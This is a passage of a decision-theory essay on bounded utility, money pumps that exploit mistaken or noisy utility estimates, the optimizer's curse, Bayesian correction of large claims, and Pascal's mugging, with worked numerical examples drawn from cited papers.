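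Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* avoids some of these problems by giving a different reason for ignoring small chances. It argues that our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. That could justify ignoring a mugger's promises, but it doesn't help with the devil's tickets or the raffle, where the agent knows the probabilities exactly.

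### Better for no one and worse for someone

Kosonen proves that an agent following a bounded theory can choose an option that is worse for someone and better for nobody. The proof concerns an agent that ranks outcomes by everyone's total well-being and gambles by the expected value of a bounded function of that total.

Suppose Alice is the only person who exists, and that an option is better for her if it gives her higher expected well-being. The safe option gives her 100 units of well-being. The risky one gives her an even chance of 50 or 160, an average of 105, so it is better for her. But if the agent maximizes the expected value of t/(t + 100), where t is total well-being, the safe option is worth 0.5 and the risky one about 0.47. The agent therefore chooses the safe option, which is worse for Alice and can't be better for anyone else, since no one else exists.

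Kosonen shows that the problem remains even if Alice is cautious too. Suppose Alice's own good follows the same curve, so that the safe option is now better for her. If other people have a million units of well-being between them, Alice's 50 or 160 units are a tiny part of the total. The bounded function is almost straight over such a small range, so the agent chooses the risky option, even though it is now worse for Alice.

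This is a serious problem for someone who wants to keep adding up well-being and also cap the utility of the total. It isn't a problem for someone whose utility is bounded only with respect to the length of their own life. Kosonen also finds that discounting small probabilities violates the same principle, so the result isn't a reason to prefer a probability threshold to a utility ceiling. A commenter on the online essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* cites Kosonen's result against bounded utility but suspects that being open to money pumps is worse.

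### Is the collapse a mistake?

An agent with the utility function x/(x + 100) wants above all to avoid dying early. A billion years is only slightly better for it than 1,000, so it would give up nearly all of the years to remove a 10% risk of getting nothing. This trade cuts its expected years from 900 million to 1,000, but expected years don't measure what the agent wants.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends this preference by introspection. Its writer tries to imagine better and better utopias and finds that each improvement adds less, as if approaching an optimum. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would never have that experience, because they could always add more. The essay also cites a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that an agent with unbounded utility can face an infinite series of bets that are each favourable but together are certain to lose utility.

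A commenter compares McGee's bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 and so on, which grows without limit if its terms are grouped one way and falls without limit if they are grouped another way. Mathematicians conclude that the series has no sum, not that there must be a largest number. The same commenter worries that an agent approaching its maximum utility would care less and less about anything new. That would be a bleak existence, but it doesn't show that the agent is choosing badly.

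Beckstead and Thomas suggest that intuitions against reckless gambles may be unreliable because people struggle to grasp enormous payoffs. The same could be true of the feeling that utopias stop improving. A simpler choice would test the agent's preferences more directly. The formula implies that the agent would be almost indifferent between 100 years for certain and a 50% chance of a billion years. Someone who would definitely take the gamble doesn't have this utility function, and the trades that reduce their expected years to 1,000 could be mistakes. Someone who finds the choice close has less reason to regret that reduction.

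The ceiling is easier to defend for a person's own years than for other people's lives. A person may have little use for a millionth century, but the billionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first. A threshold is harder to defend as a preference in either case. An agent that gives up a chance to save 10⁸⁰ lives for a chance to save one, because the second chance is a trillionth of a percent higher, may still value all those lives equally.

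An agent that isn't sure whether its utility should be bounded may find it hard to stay cautious. Beckstead and Thomas show this for an agent that ranks prospects by expected utility and follows its candidate theories of value whenever they all agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent's utility is then a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If one theory's utility is unbounded, so is the sum, and the agent is reckless however little it believes that theory. Some philosophers avoid this by saying we should follow only the theory we find most likely.

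Even an agent that is sure it wants a ceiling on its utility needs to know the shape of its utility function very precisely. Trading a billion years at 90% for 10,000 years at 91% raises expected value by only about 0.1%, so slightly overestimating the utility of 10,000 years could make a losing trade look like a gain.

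## How do wrong utility estimates turn these trades into an exploit?

The ratio test requires the utility of each payoff, but an agent has only its own estimates. If it overrates small payoffs compared with large ones, it will accept some trades of payoff size for probability that lower its true expected value, and anyone who notices the mistake can offer it those trades. The agent's losses can be large but are limited if it makes the same mistake every time, whereas it can lose almost everything if its estimates change from one offer to the next.

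### A consistent mistake

Imagine a foundation so rich that a million dollars hardly matters to it, so we can treat its true utility as equal to the dollars it wins. Its manager, however, rates each payoff by the square root of the dollars, which might suit the manager's own finances better. The foundation holds a 1% chance of $1,000,000, and a dealer offers three trades in a row. (The numbers are invented.)

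| Prospect | Estimated utility | Estimated expected value | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 at 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| $40,000 at 6% | 200 | 12 | 2,400 |
| $2,500 at 30% | 50 | 15 | 750 |
| $400 at 90% | 20 | 18 | 360 |

The manager accepts all three trades. In the first, the probability grows by a factor of 6 and the payoff shrinks by a factor of 25, so the true expected value falls by about three quarters. But the manager thinks utility shrinks by a factor of only 5, the square root of 25, so the trade passes the test.

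By the end, the estimated expected value has risen by 80%, while the true expected value has fallen by 96%. The dealer has traded a prospect worth $360 for one worth $10,000, for an expected profit of $9,640.

Someone who really had square-root utility would be right to make the same trades, so the trades alone don't show that a utility estimate is wrong. Losing money on average doesn't prove exploitation either. *Pre-Decision Side-Bet Sequences* (Kaivanto and Peel, 2017) gives the example of a gambler whose utilities are correct. The gambler has $10,000 and logarithmic utility, and is indifferent to paying $5,000 for an even chance of $15,000 or nothing. It is worth betting $573 at roulette first and buying the gamble only after a win. If that bet loses, a smaller one at longer odds is worth making, and so on for up to six rounds, until the stakes are down to pennies. The casino makes about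 $18 on average from the series, but each bet raises the gambler's expected utility.

The opposite mistake leads the manager to give up probability for larger payoffs. If the square root were the foundation's true utility and the manager counted dollars instead, the dealer could offer the same prospects in reverse order. The estimated expected value would then rise from 360 to 10,000 while the true expected value fell from 18 to 10.

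### Why the errors in the middle cancel

Write û(x) for the agent's estimate of a payoff's utility and u(x) for the true utility. The error factor is e(x) = û(x)/u(x), so the true utility is û(x)/e(x). Substituting this into the true expected values before and after n trades gives

[pₙ × u(xₙ)] / [p₀ × u(x₀)] = {[pₙ × û(xₙ)] / [p₀ × û(x₀)]} / {e(xₙ) / e(x₀)}.

The true change equals the estimated change divided by the ratio of the error factors at the two ends. The foundation's error factor is 1/1,000 at $1,000,000 and 1/20 at $400, so the ratio is 50. The estimated expected value grew by a factor of 1.8, so the true expected value changed by a factor of 1.8/50 = 0.036.

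The errors for $40,000 and $2,500 cancel out in this calculation. For example, the manager uses the same wrong figure for $40,000 when acquiring that prospect and when giving it up, so the error makes the first trade look better and the second look worse by the same factor. The dealer could therefore have caused the same loss with one direct swap. The manager would sell the original ticket for a sure $101, because the square root of 101 is slightly more than 10.

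An error of the same size everywhere, such as doubling every utility, is harmless because the error ratio is then 1.

A fixed set of estimates limits the loss, because the agent accepts a trade only if its estimated expected value rises. For the square-root mistake, this means that

pₙ × √xₙ > p₀ × √x₀.

Squaring both sides gives pₙ² × xₙ > p₀² × x₀. Since no probability exceeds 1, pₙ × xₙ is at least as large as pₙ² × xₙ, so

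pₙ × xₙ > p₀ × (p₀ × x₀).

The fraction of its true expected value that the agent keeps is therefore larger than its starting probability. The foundation's starting probability was 1%, so any series of trades would leave it with more than $100 of its expected $10,000.

The dealer also can't lead the manager through a series of trades that returns to the starting position at a loss. Fixed estimates protect an agent from finite money pumps just as well as the right utilities would, as long as the agent's estimated expected values are finite.

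The manager may not be irrational by the usual standard. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the exploiter know nothing the agent doesn't, because losing to someone better informed doesn't necessarily show irrationality. This exploit fails that requirement, since the dealer knows what money is worth to the foundation and the manager doesn't.

### Estimating afresh at each offer

Suppose an agent re-estimates the utility of both payoffs at every offer instead of keeping fixed estimates. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10%. A dealer offers a trade towards probability that lowers the true expected value by 5%. The two errors together have a standard deviation of about 14%, so the trade looks like a gain about 36% of the time.

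If the agent refuses, the dealer can ask again. The dealer needs about three offers on average to get one bad trade accepted. After 14 accepted trades the agent has lost half its true expected value, and after 90, or about 250 offers, it has lost 99%.

The agent buys a prospect on one estimate and gives it up on another, so the errors no longer cancel and the payoff no longer has a floor. The ceiling on probability doesn't help much either. If each trade multiplies the probability by 1.001, 90 trades raise it from 50% to only about 55%.

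An agent that insists on a bigger gain before trading will lose more slowly, but it will still lose. If it trades only when the new prospect looks at least 30% better, it will accept the bad trade between 1% and 2% of the time. The dealer then needs thousands of offers, which might still be worthwhile if they are easy to make.

This agent can also pay fees only to end up with the prospect it started with. Suppose the dealer offers to swap a prospect for an equally good one, for a fee worth 5% of the prospect's value, and later offers to swap back for the same fee. The agent will eventually accept both trades. The online essay *Money pumping* calls a money pump strong if it returns the victim to exactly the same assets before any lottery is settled. The exploiter can then repeat it until the victim runs out of cash or their preferences change. Here the pump works because the agent's preferences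 change. At any one moment, the agent ranks prospects by expected value and has no cycle in its preferences.

Random errors in utility estimates would do much less harm if nobody picked offers to exploit them. An agent offered equal numbers of trades that gain 5% and trades that lose 5% would accept about 63% of the good ones and 36% of the bad ones, so it would come out ahead.

People's choices are often unstable. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), a large majority of people gave different answers when asked the same questions several times. They did so even when the repetitions were consecutive and they had been warned about them, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. But some may have varied their answers deliberately, in which case their valuations needn't have changed.

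An agent can also get a fresh but unreliable estimate by asking someone who has already tried the gamble. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) study agents who look at one earlier buyer of a lottery and buy it if that person did well. A trader can sell these agents lotteries that harm them, and the same habit can support speculative trading in a worthless asset.

Judging each option by a single past result also favors trading payoff size for probability. If the manager compared one past holder of a 1% chance of $1,000,000 with one past holder of a 90% chance of $400, the second would have won more about 89% of the time.

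### Losses too small to notice

An agent can also go wrong by ignoring small differences. Suppose its true utility equals its payoff in dollars, but it overlooks any cut in payoff of less than 3%. It starts with a 50% chance of $1,000,000, and each offer cuts the payoff by 2% and multiplies the probability by 1.001. The agent notices only the better odds, so it accepts every offer. After 100 trades it has a 55% chance of about $133,000, and its expected payoff has fallen from $500,000 to about $73,000.

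Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* discusses a lawn that people keep walking across to save time. No single crossing does visible damage, but a great many ruin the lawn, and the time saved isn't worth that. An agent with preferences like these prefers each prospect to the one before it, but can easily see that the last is worse than the first, so its preferences form a cycle. The dealer can therefore charge it to swap back to the first prospect and then start again.

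Looking ahead protects the agent from some dealers. Suppose it knows that there will be at most 100 offers and that the dealer will leave for good after any refusal. The agent would accept the last offer, so accepting the one before would lead to two cuts, or about 4% in total. It would notice a loss that size, so it would refuse the second-to-last offer. Working backwards in the same way, it refuses the first offer.

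The reasoning fails if the dealer makes all 100 offers whatever the agent does. If the agent expects to accept every later offer, refusing now means ending up with 99 payoff cuts instead of 100. It can't tell those two payoffs apart, so it prefers the slightly better odds and accepts. The same is true at every offer, so the agent makes all 100 trades even though it knows their combined effect.

Rabinowicz showed that a persistent exploiter can pump agents with cyclic preferences in this way even if they use foresight. A similar pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* has the weakness that the agent must keep trusting its own future rationality even after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson avoids that assumption by charging the fee at the start, as in the version where the academic pays to keep the professorship.

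Rabinowicz doubts that being exploitable is enough to show someone is irrational. He compares cyclic preferences with probabilities that violate a principle called Reflection, which requires people's current probabilities to match the ones they expect to have later. A bookmaker can also exploit people who violate Reflection, but again only by being persistent.

### Measuring losses from inconsistent choices

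Economists have turned the money pump into a measure of how inconsistent a shopper is. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods, say apples and pears. When an apple costs $1 and a pear $2, a shopper buys one apple and two pears. When the prices are reversed, the shopper buys two apples and one pear.

The shopper paid $5 for each basket on a day when the other would have cost $4. A trader could buy the cheaper basket each time and sell the shopper the more expensive one, ending up with no fruit and a $2 profit, which is 20% of the $10 the shopper spent.

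Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, call this percentage the money pump index. They calculated it from two years of supermarket food purchases by 494 households. Of these, 396 made inconsistent choices at least once, but the typical loss was only about 6% of spending, or $13 on a monthly food bill of $213. Errors in the recorded prices, mainly from coupons, could account for the inconsistencies, although Echenique, Lee and Shum acknowledge that their test rejects rationality too rarely.

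The same paper considers a consumer who uses one utility function for some purchases and another for the rest, much like the agent with fresh estimates. Echenique and colleagues show that even a tiny change in prices can make this consumer exploitable, and that the more the purchases under the two functions differ, the more the consumer can lose. They looked for signs of such switching in seasonal ice cream purchases and found none. The average index was 1.5% for summer compared with winter, and 2.2% for winter compared with spring.

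A positive index doesn't always indicate a mistake. Lanier and colleagues point out that someone who buys more festive food at the holidays, when it costs more, is open to a money pump but may be behaving sensibly. Similarly, an agent may be right to change its estimates when its circumstances change.

A bigger problem here is that an index of zero doesn't mean the agent's utilities are right. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most money a trader could extract equals the utility the consumer loses, but they measure that loss against whichever utility function makes it smallest. The foundation's manager follows the square-root function perfectly, so this kind of measure would show no loss, even though 96% of the expected value is gone.

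### Small errors near a ceiling

Errors in utility estimates matter more when utility is close to a ceiling, because payoffs of very different sizes then have nearly the same utility. The bounded agent in the previous section, whose utility for x years of life was x/(x + 100), narrowly preferred a 91% chance of 10,000 years to a 90% chance of a billion. If it had estimated the utility of 10,000 years as 0.98 instead of 0.99, the 91% chance would have had an expected utility of 0.892, below the 0.9 of the alternative, and the agent would have kept its chance at a billion years.

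Changing the 100 in the formula to 200 is enough to make that difference. This number is the lifespan at which utility reaches half its maximum, and few people could say confidently whether theirs is 100 or 200 years.

Every lifespan of 9,900 years or more has a utility between 0.99 and 1, so an agent whose estimates can be off by 1% can barely tell these lifespans apart by utility. With random errors of 10%, it would swap a 90% chance of a billion years for a 90.1% chance of 10,000 years almost half the time.

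If the formula is right, that swap lowers the agent's expected value by less than 1%. The loss is far larger if the agent actually values every year equally and has only assumed a ceiling. The earlier series of trades moved the agent from a 90% chance of a billion years to 1,000 years for certain, and raised its estimated expected value by 1%. The ratio of the errors at the two ends is about 909,000, so the true expected value fell by a factor of 900,000.

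With the square-root mistake, the agent still kept a share of its true expected value larger than its starting probability, but with a mistaken ceiling on utility, there is no such minimum. An agent with this ceiling would settle for the same 10,000 years however many it started with, so the more years it starts with, the more it can lose.

### Which defences work?

An agent might try to protect itself in several ways, but how well each one works depends on the mistake.

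| Defence | Consistent but wrong estimates | Fresh estimates at each offer | Overlooked small losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each new prospect with the original | No help | Makes large losses very unlikely | Stops the series almost at once |
| Fix one table of utilities in advance | No help | Limits the loss | Works if the table includes small differences |
| Plan for the whole series | No help | Works if the agent sticks to the plan | Can fail if the dealer repeats refused offers |
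| Watch for circular trades | No help | Catches only circles | Catches only circles |

Comparing each new prospect with the original works well against small losses that add up. The agent that overlooks a 2% cut would notice the total cut of 4% at the second trade. If it makes a fresh estimate each time, it will still accept some bad trades at first. But once a prospect is worth half as much as the original, 10% errors would make it look better less than once in 100,000 tries. The agent has to keep using the same original prospect, though. If it switches each morning to comparing offers with whatever it then holds, the dealer can take a little more every day.

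If the agent writes down one utility for each payoff in advance, the errors cancel again. These utilities can still contain random errors, and a dealer who knows them can look for the prospect that the agent overrates most. Among 1,000 prospects with 10% errors, the largest overestimate will typically be about 30%, so the dealer might take about a quarter of the agent's true expected value. After that, the dealer can gain little more, because the agent will trade this prospect for a less overrated one only if the new one is actually better.

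Planning requires the agent to decide at the start which prospect it wants to end up with, then ignore later estimates that make other trades look attractive. This policy is known as resolute choice. Gustafsson considers six versions of it and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. If an agent now prefers, all things considered, to abandon its plan, having made the plan is not in itself a reason to continue. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent can't be exploited but denies that rationality requires resoluteness.

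These objections seem weaker when the agent's preferences change only because of random errors. Its latest estimate is no more accurate than the ones it used to make the plan, so it has no good reason to favor the latest one. Sticking to the plan is then a sensible response to unreliable information, and needn't mean acting against what the agent really prefers.

Watching for circular trades is the least useful defence here, because a dealer who keeps offering smaller payoffs at better odds never brings the agent back to a prospect it has held before. Measuring the damage from circular trades can also be difficult. Echenique and colleagues calculated that 26 shopping periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, and they checked only those with up to four purchases. Checking whether any inconsistency exists can be done quickly, but Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove in a comment on that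 paper that computing the average or median money pump index is hard for large datasets.

None of these defences would protect the foundation, because all four test whether the manager's estimates are consistent with each other, and they are. On the manager's figures, which were fixed from the start, the last prospect beats the original by 18 to 10. Planning the whole series in advance would lead the manager straight to the 90% chance of $400, and the trades never form a cycle.

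Competition between dealers could protect the manager where the manager's own checks can't. The manager would sell the original ticket for $101, but if several dealers knew that it was worth $10,000 on average, they would bid against each other and push the price up. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) shows more generally that competition can protect consumers whom a single seller could exploit. In its model of a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with.

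But their result doesn't require anyone to know what is good for the consumer, and it doesn't rule out every bad exchange. It is also harder to apply to lives saved or extra years of life, which have no market price that could reveal a mistaken estimate. For these payoffs, the agent needs other evidence of how wrong its estimates are likely to be.

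## How should an agent correct for unreliable estimates?

A dealer can profit from an agent's random errors by finding the prospect the agent overrates most. Even without a dealer, an agent that searches for the best prospect can end up choosing one it has overrated, because overrated prospects are more likely to look best. The usual remedy is to put less trust in less reliable estimates, but too much distrust can also lead to bad trades.

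### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the problem its name. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

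The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best of three options 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. At three standard deviations apart, it almost always picks the best option, and the average disappointment falls to 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

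A commenter on the online essay shows how the curse can lead to a wrong choice. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. One label is exact and reads 50. For each of the other nine, someone rolled two twenty-sided dice and added the difference between them to the true number of coins. The highest of these nine labels reads 60, but each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the highest label gets five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 holds.

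Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the agent believed about options of that kind before making the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves), then

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean,

where w is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the prior's variance and the error's variance. A precise estimate has a w near 1 and barely moves. A rough one has a w near 0 and moves almost all the way to the prior mean.

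The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so the true numbers of coins probably have a variance of only about 5. That makes w about 0.07, and the corrected estimate for the box labelled 60 is 49.4. The agent should therefore take the box labelled 50. Statisticians call this approach, in which the prior comes from the group of labels, hierarchical modelling. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did a paper by the blogger a year later.

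If the prior is right, each corrected estimate is the average true value of all the options that would have produced that estimate, so it is right on average even for the option the agent picks. This answers another commenter's objection that correcting the estimates just produces new estimates with the same problem.

If all the options have the same prior and equally reliable estimates, shrinking the estimates toward that prior keeps the options in the same order. The agent makes the same choice but expects less from it. The order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others, which is often the case when an agent compares a huge payoff with a modest one.

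### Karnofsky's argument about large claims

Holden Karnofsky applied this idea to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who choose charities by rough expected value calculations without asking how reliable those calculations are.

In one of Karnofsky's examples, a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate corrected for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 4.0 and the second 4.7.

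For larger claims, Karnofsky uses a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever units measure the value of an action. Someone claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. The weight on the claim is then 1/(1 + X²), so the corrected value is

X / (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Karnofsky concludes that a threat to harm 100 people should count for less than a threat to harm one.

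Karnofsky contrasts this with assuming that a calculation is 99.99% likely to be worthless. Even that seemingly very cautious assumption leaves the claim worth 0.0001 × X, which still grows without limit as X increases.

Karnofsky's result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error had a standard deviation of 3 for every claim, the corrected value would be X/10, and a large enough claim could still outweigh anything else.

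It also relies on the normal distribution's very thin tails, which make extreme values almost impossible. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, calculates that a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. It argues that nothing in our experience justifies so much confidence that very effective actions don't exist.

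The reply gives a simpler example. An invention has a 50% chance of being worth 1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worth nothing. An analyst reports the correct value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. A report of 100 is four times as likely if the invention is worth 100 as it is if the invention is worth less, but it raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54. This result depends heavily on the prior: if the unlikely value were 10,000, with the same prior probability, a report of 10,000 would bring the expected value to about 4.5.

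A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution, has thicker tails. In the table, this prior has a median of 1, and the natural logarithm of the value has a standard deviation of 1. Each error multiplies the true value by a random factor. The logarithm of that factor has a standard deviation of 1 for moderate errors and 3 for large ones.

| Claim | Normal prior, error as large as the claim | Log-normal prior, moderate errors | Log-normal prior, large errors |
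|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 13 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,284 | 6.2 |

With the log-normal prior, a larger claim is always worth more, though the increase is very slow when errors are large. For large claims, the normal column behaves like the power law for promises with a = 2, where smaller promises were worth more. The column with moderate errors matches a = 0.5, where larger promises were worth more. So the shape of the prior can determine whether an agent gains by trading towards probability or towards size.

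The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that estimates need correcting, but thought that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior suits Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky replied that most of the argument doesn't depend on the exact distribution. That is true of the advice to distrust rough estimates, but the claim that a bigger threat should carry less weight does depend on it.

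### Russell's plan for future muggings

Karnofsky's method corrects the size of a payoff, but an agent can also misjudge its probability. Russell (2022) examines this mistake in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, which continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal is pleased with the deal he made for his wallet and expects to meet more muggers tomorrow. His friend Arnauld persuades him to decide now how he will respond, taking into account that he might misjudge their honesty.

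In one example, Pascal may meet either of two equally common types of mugger. Given all the evidence of their appearance, one type has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell them apart, so whichever probability he guesses, their true average chance of being honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Each mugger asks Pascal to guess the probability, then promises enough happy days that giving up the wallet, which is worth one day, seems to offer a 50% return. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, he has overestimated the average probability by a factor of two, so the offer is really worth about 0.75 days and he should plan to refuse it. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as many days, so the offer is worth about 7,500 days and Pascal should plan to accept it.

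Pascal objects that if his guesses are useless, he should ignore them and use the average. Arnauld agrees, but points out that Pascal's real judgements are neither useless nor perfect. Pascal should adjust his beliefs somewhat when he sees a mugger, and he could misjudge how much.

Arnauld's second model uses log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For tiny probabilities this is almost the logarithm of p, so an error of one unit in base 10 is a factor of ten. Pascal is equally likely to be a factor of ten too high or too low. These errors cancel on the log scale, but not in the probability he multiplies by the payoff. For example, if the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵, estimates of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ average 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost four times too high. Pascal's estimates of small probabilities will therefore be too high on average.

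Suppose Pascal's prior for the correct probability is centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and his estimation error has a standard deviation of three orders. Russell writes that Pascal should then cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225, and raise an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by a factor of about 1,500. But these figures match a prior centred on 10⁻²⁰, not 10⁻¹⁶.

| Pascal's estimate | Corrected, prior centred on 10⁻¹⁶ | Corrected, prior centred on 10⁻²⁰ |
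|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

With the prior Russell describes, Pascal should therefore raise an estimate of 10⁻¹² slightly and cut only estimates above about 4 × 10⁻¹², the prior's average probability. This average is far above the prior's centre because the few relatively honest muggers contribute most of it. At least for calculating expected value, an estimate below the average is more likely to be too low than its distance from the centre suggests.

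The strange main conclusion still holds after the arithmetic is corrected. Pascal should lower his probability estimate for a mugger who seems unusually honest and raise it for one who seems unusually dishonest. He still gives the honest-looking mugger the higher probability in both columns. But each mugger sets the promise according to Pascal's uncorrected estimate, so the dishonest-looking one promises far more. If that estimate is too low, the promise is much larger than it needed to be.

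Such corrections also can't remove recklessness. For any estimate, the correction divides the probability by some finite number, and a mugger can multiply the promised payoff by a larger one. The probability in this model doesn't fall as the promise grows, so Pascal will always accept a large enough offer. Even if it did fall, a reckless agent would still take long shots whose odds it knows exactly, such as the devil's tickets, because they involve no estimation error to correct.

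Russell thinks the model may be more useful for ordinary decisions, such as choosing between a well-understood charity and a speculative one. Nobody adjusts the speculative charity's payoff to exploit the donor, so correcting an overestimated probability can improve the donor's choice.

### Correcting utilities

Near the end of the dialogue, Arnauld asks Pascal, "How confident are you really about your utilities?" Pascal has no answer, but an agent can correct unreliable utility estimates by combining each one with a prior. It then applies the ratio test to the corrected estimates.

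Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a payoff whose utility it estimates at 1,000. Someone offers to replace this with a 10% chance of a payoff whose utility it estimates at 60. The agent's prior for payoffs of this kind is normal, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 300. It knows the smaller payoff well, so correcting that estimate barely changes it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Standard deviation of the error in the 1,000 | Corrected utility | Expected value of the 1% chance | Expected value of the 10% chance | Accept the trade? |
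|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | No |
| 150 | 820 | 8.2 | 6 | No |
| 600 | 280 | 2.8 | 6 | Yes |

Correction favours the likelier prospect here because the agent's estimate of the larger payoff is high but unreliable. This situation is probably common, since people have more experience of modest payoffs than of enormous ones. But correction can also favour the long shot. If the agent's unreliable estimate of the larger payoff's utility were 20 instead of 1,000, the same formula would raise it to 84.

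An agent can also correct too much. The reply to Karnofsky warns against counting the prior twice, which happens if the person who made the estimate has already allowed for how rare large payoffs are. If the 1,000 already includes that allowance, cutting it to 280 leads the agent to choose an expected value of 6 over one of 10.

Correcting figures that contain no error can be even worse. In the previous section, the foundation lost 96% of its expected value because its manager used the square roots of dollar amounts instead of the amounts themselves. Suppose a more cautious manager starts with the right figures but treats each one as a rough estimate and corrects it using the log-normal prior with moderate errors from the earlier table. The corrected values are proportional to the square roots of the original ones, so this manager would accept the same three trades and lose the same 96%.

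An agent that makes fresh estimates at every offer needs a different prior, one about the trades themselves. This prior protects the agent only if it reflects the fact that the dealer chooses offers for the dealer's own benefit. Suppose the agent believes that the dealer's trades lose 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and its estimate of each trade's gain has an error of 14%. The estimated gain must then exceed about 39% before the corrected gain is positive. If the agent instead assumed that trades were neutral on average, correction would shrink every apparent gain but never turn one into a loss, so the agent would accept exactly the same trades as it would without correction.

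### When the exact utilities don't matter

All these corrections require the agent to know roughly how wrong its estimates tend to be. It can avoid this problem when one prospect stochastically dominates another, because the dominant prospect is better whatever the exact shape of the agent's utility function.

Few gambles dominate their alternatives when considered alone. But *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) shows that many do once an agent accounts for its background uncertainty, which is its uncertainty about the value of everything its choice doesn't affect.

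Suppose an action has an equal chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Doing nothing avoids the death, so neither option dominates. But suppose the agent cares about the total value of the world and is very uncertain about it. For any given total, the gamble helps if the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives and the gamble saves two. It hurts if the rest of the world reaches the total with less than one life to spare and the gamble causes a death. If the background uncertainty is wide and smooth enough, falling short by up to two lives is nearly twice as likely as having less than one to spare. Whatever the total, the gamble then raises the chance of reaching it, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

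Tarsney's numerical example involves fairly modest uncertainty. The agent is 95% sure that the background value lies within a range 1,000 lives wide. An action has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance, p, of saving some lives.

| Lives saved if it succeeds | The action has the higher expected payoff if p is above | It stochastically dominates doing nothing if p is above |
|---|---|---|
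| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

With two lives at stake, dominance requires almost the same choices as maximising expected payoff. With 2,000 lives, there is a wide gap between the two thresholds, where the agent may take or refuse the gamble. Adding more lives doesn't lower the 0.30% threshold, because below that probability the gamble makes the very worst totals more likely, however many lives it might save.

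This gives Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger without assuming that the mugger's honesty becomes less likely in proportion to what he promises. The probability Pascal assigns to the mugger being honest only has to fall below the threshold. Tarsney thinks Pascal may then either refuse or pay.

The threshold falls as background uncertainty grows, so someone who is less sure about the rest of the world has less freedom to ignore long shots. Tarsney considers a range of 1,000 lives implausibly narrow for someone who cares about the total value of the world. If the range were 1,000 times wider, the threshold for very large prizes would fall from 0.30% to about 3 in a million.

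Background uncertainty can also rule out trading payoff size for a higher probability. Tarsney points out that the standard axioms allow an agent to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. With the 1,000-life range of background uncertainty in the example, the 50% chance stochastically dominates. An agent whose utility depends on the total value of the world should therefore keep the 50% chance, even if its utility has a ceiling. But dominance would still allow the agent to swap a 1% chance of saving any number of lives for the certainty of saving ten.

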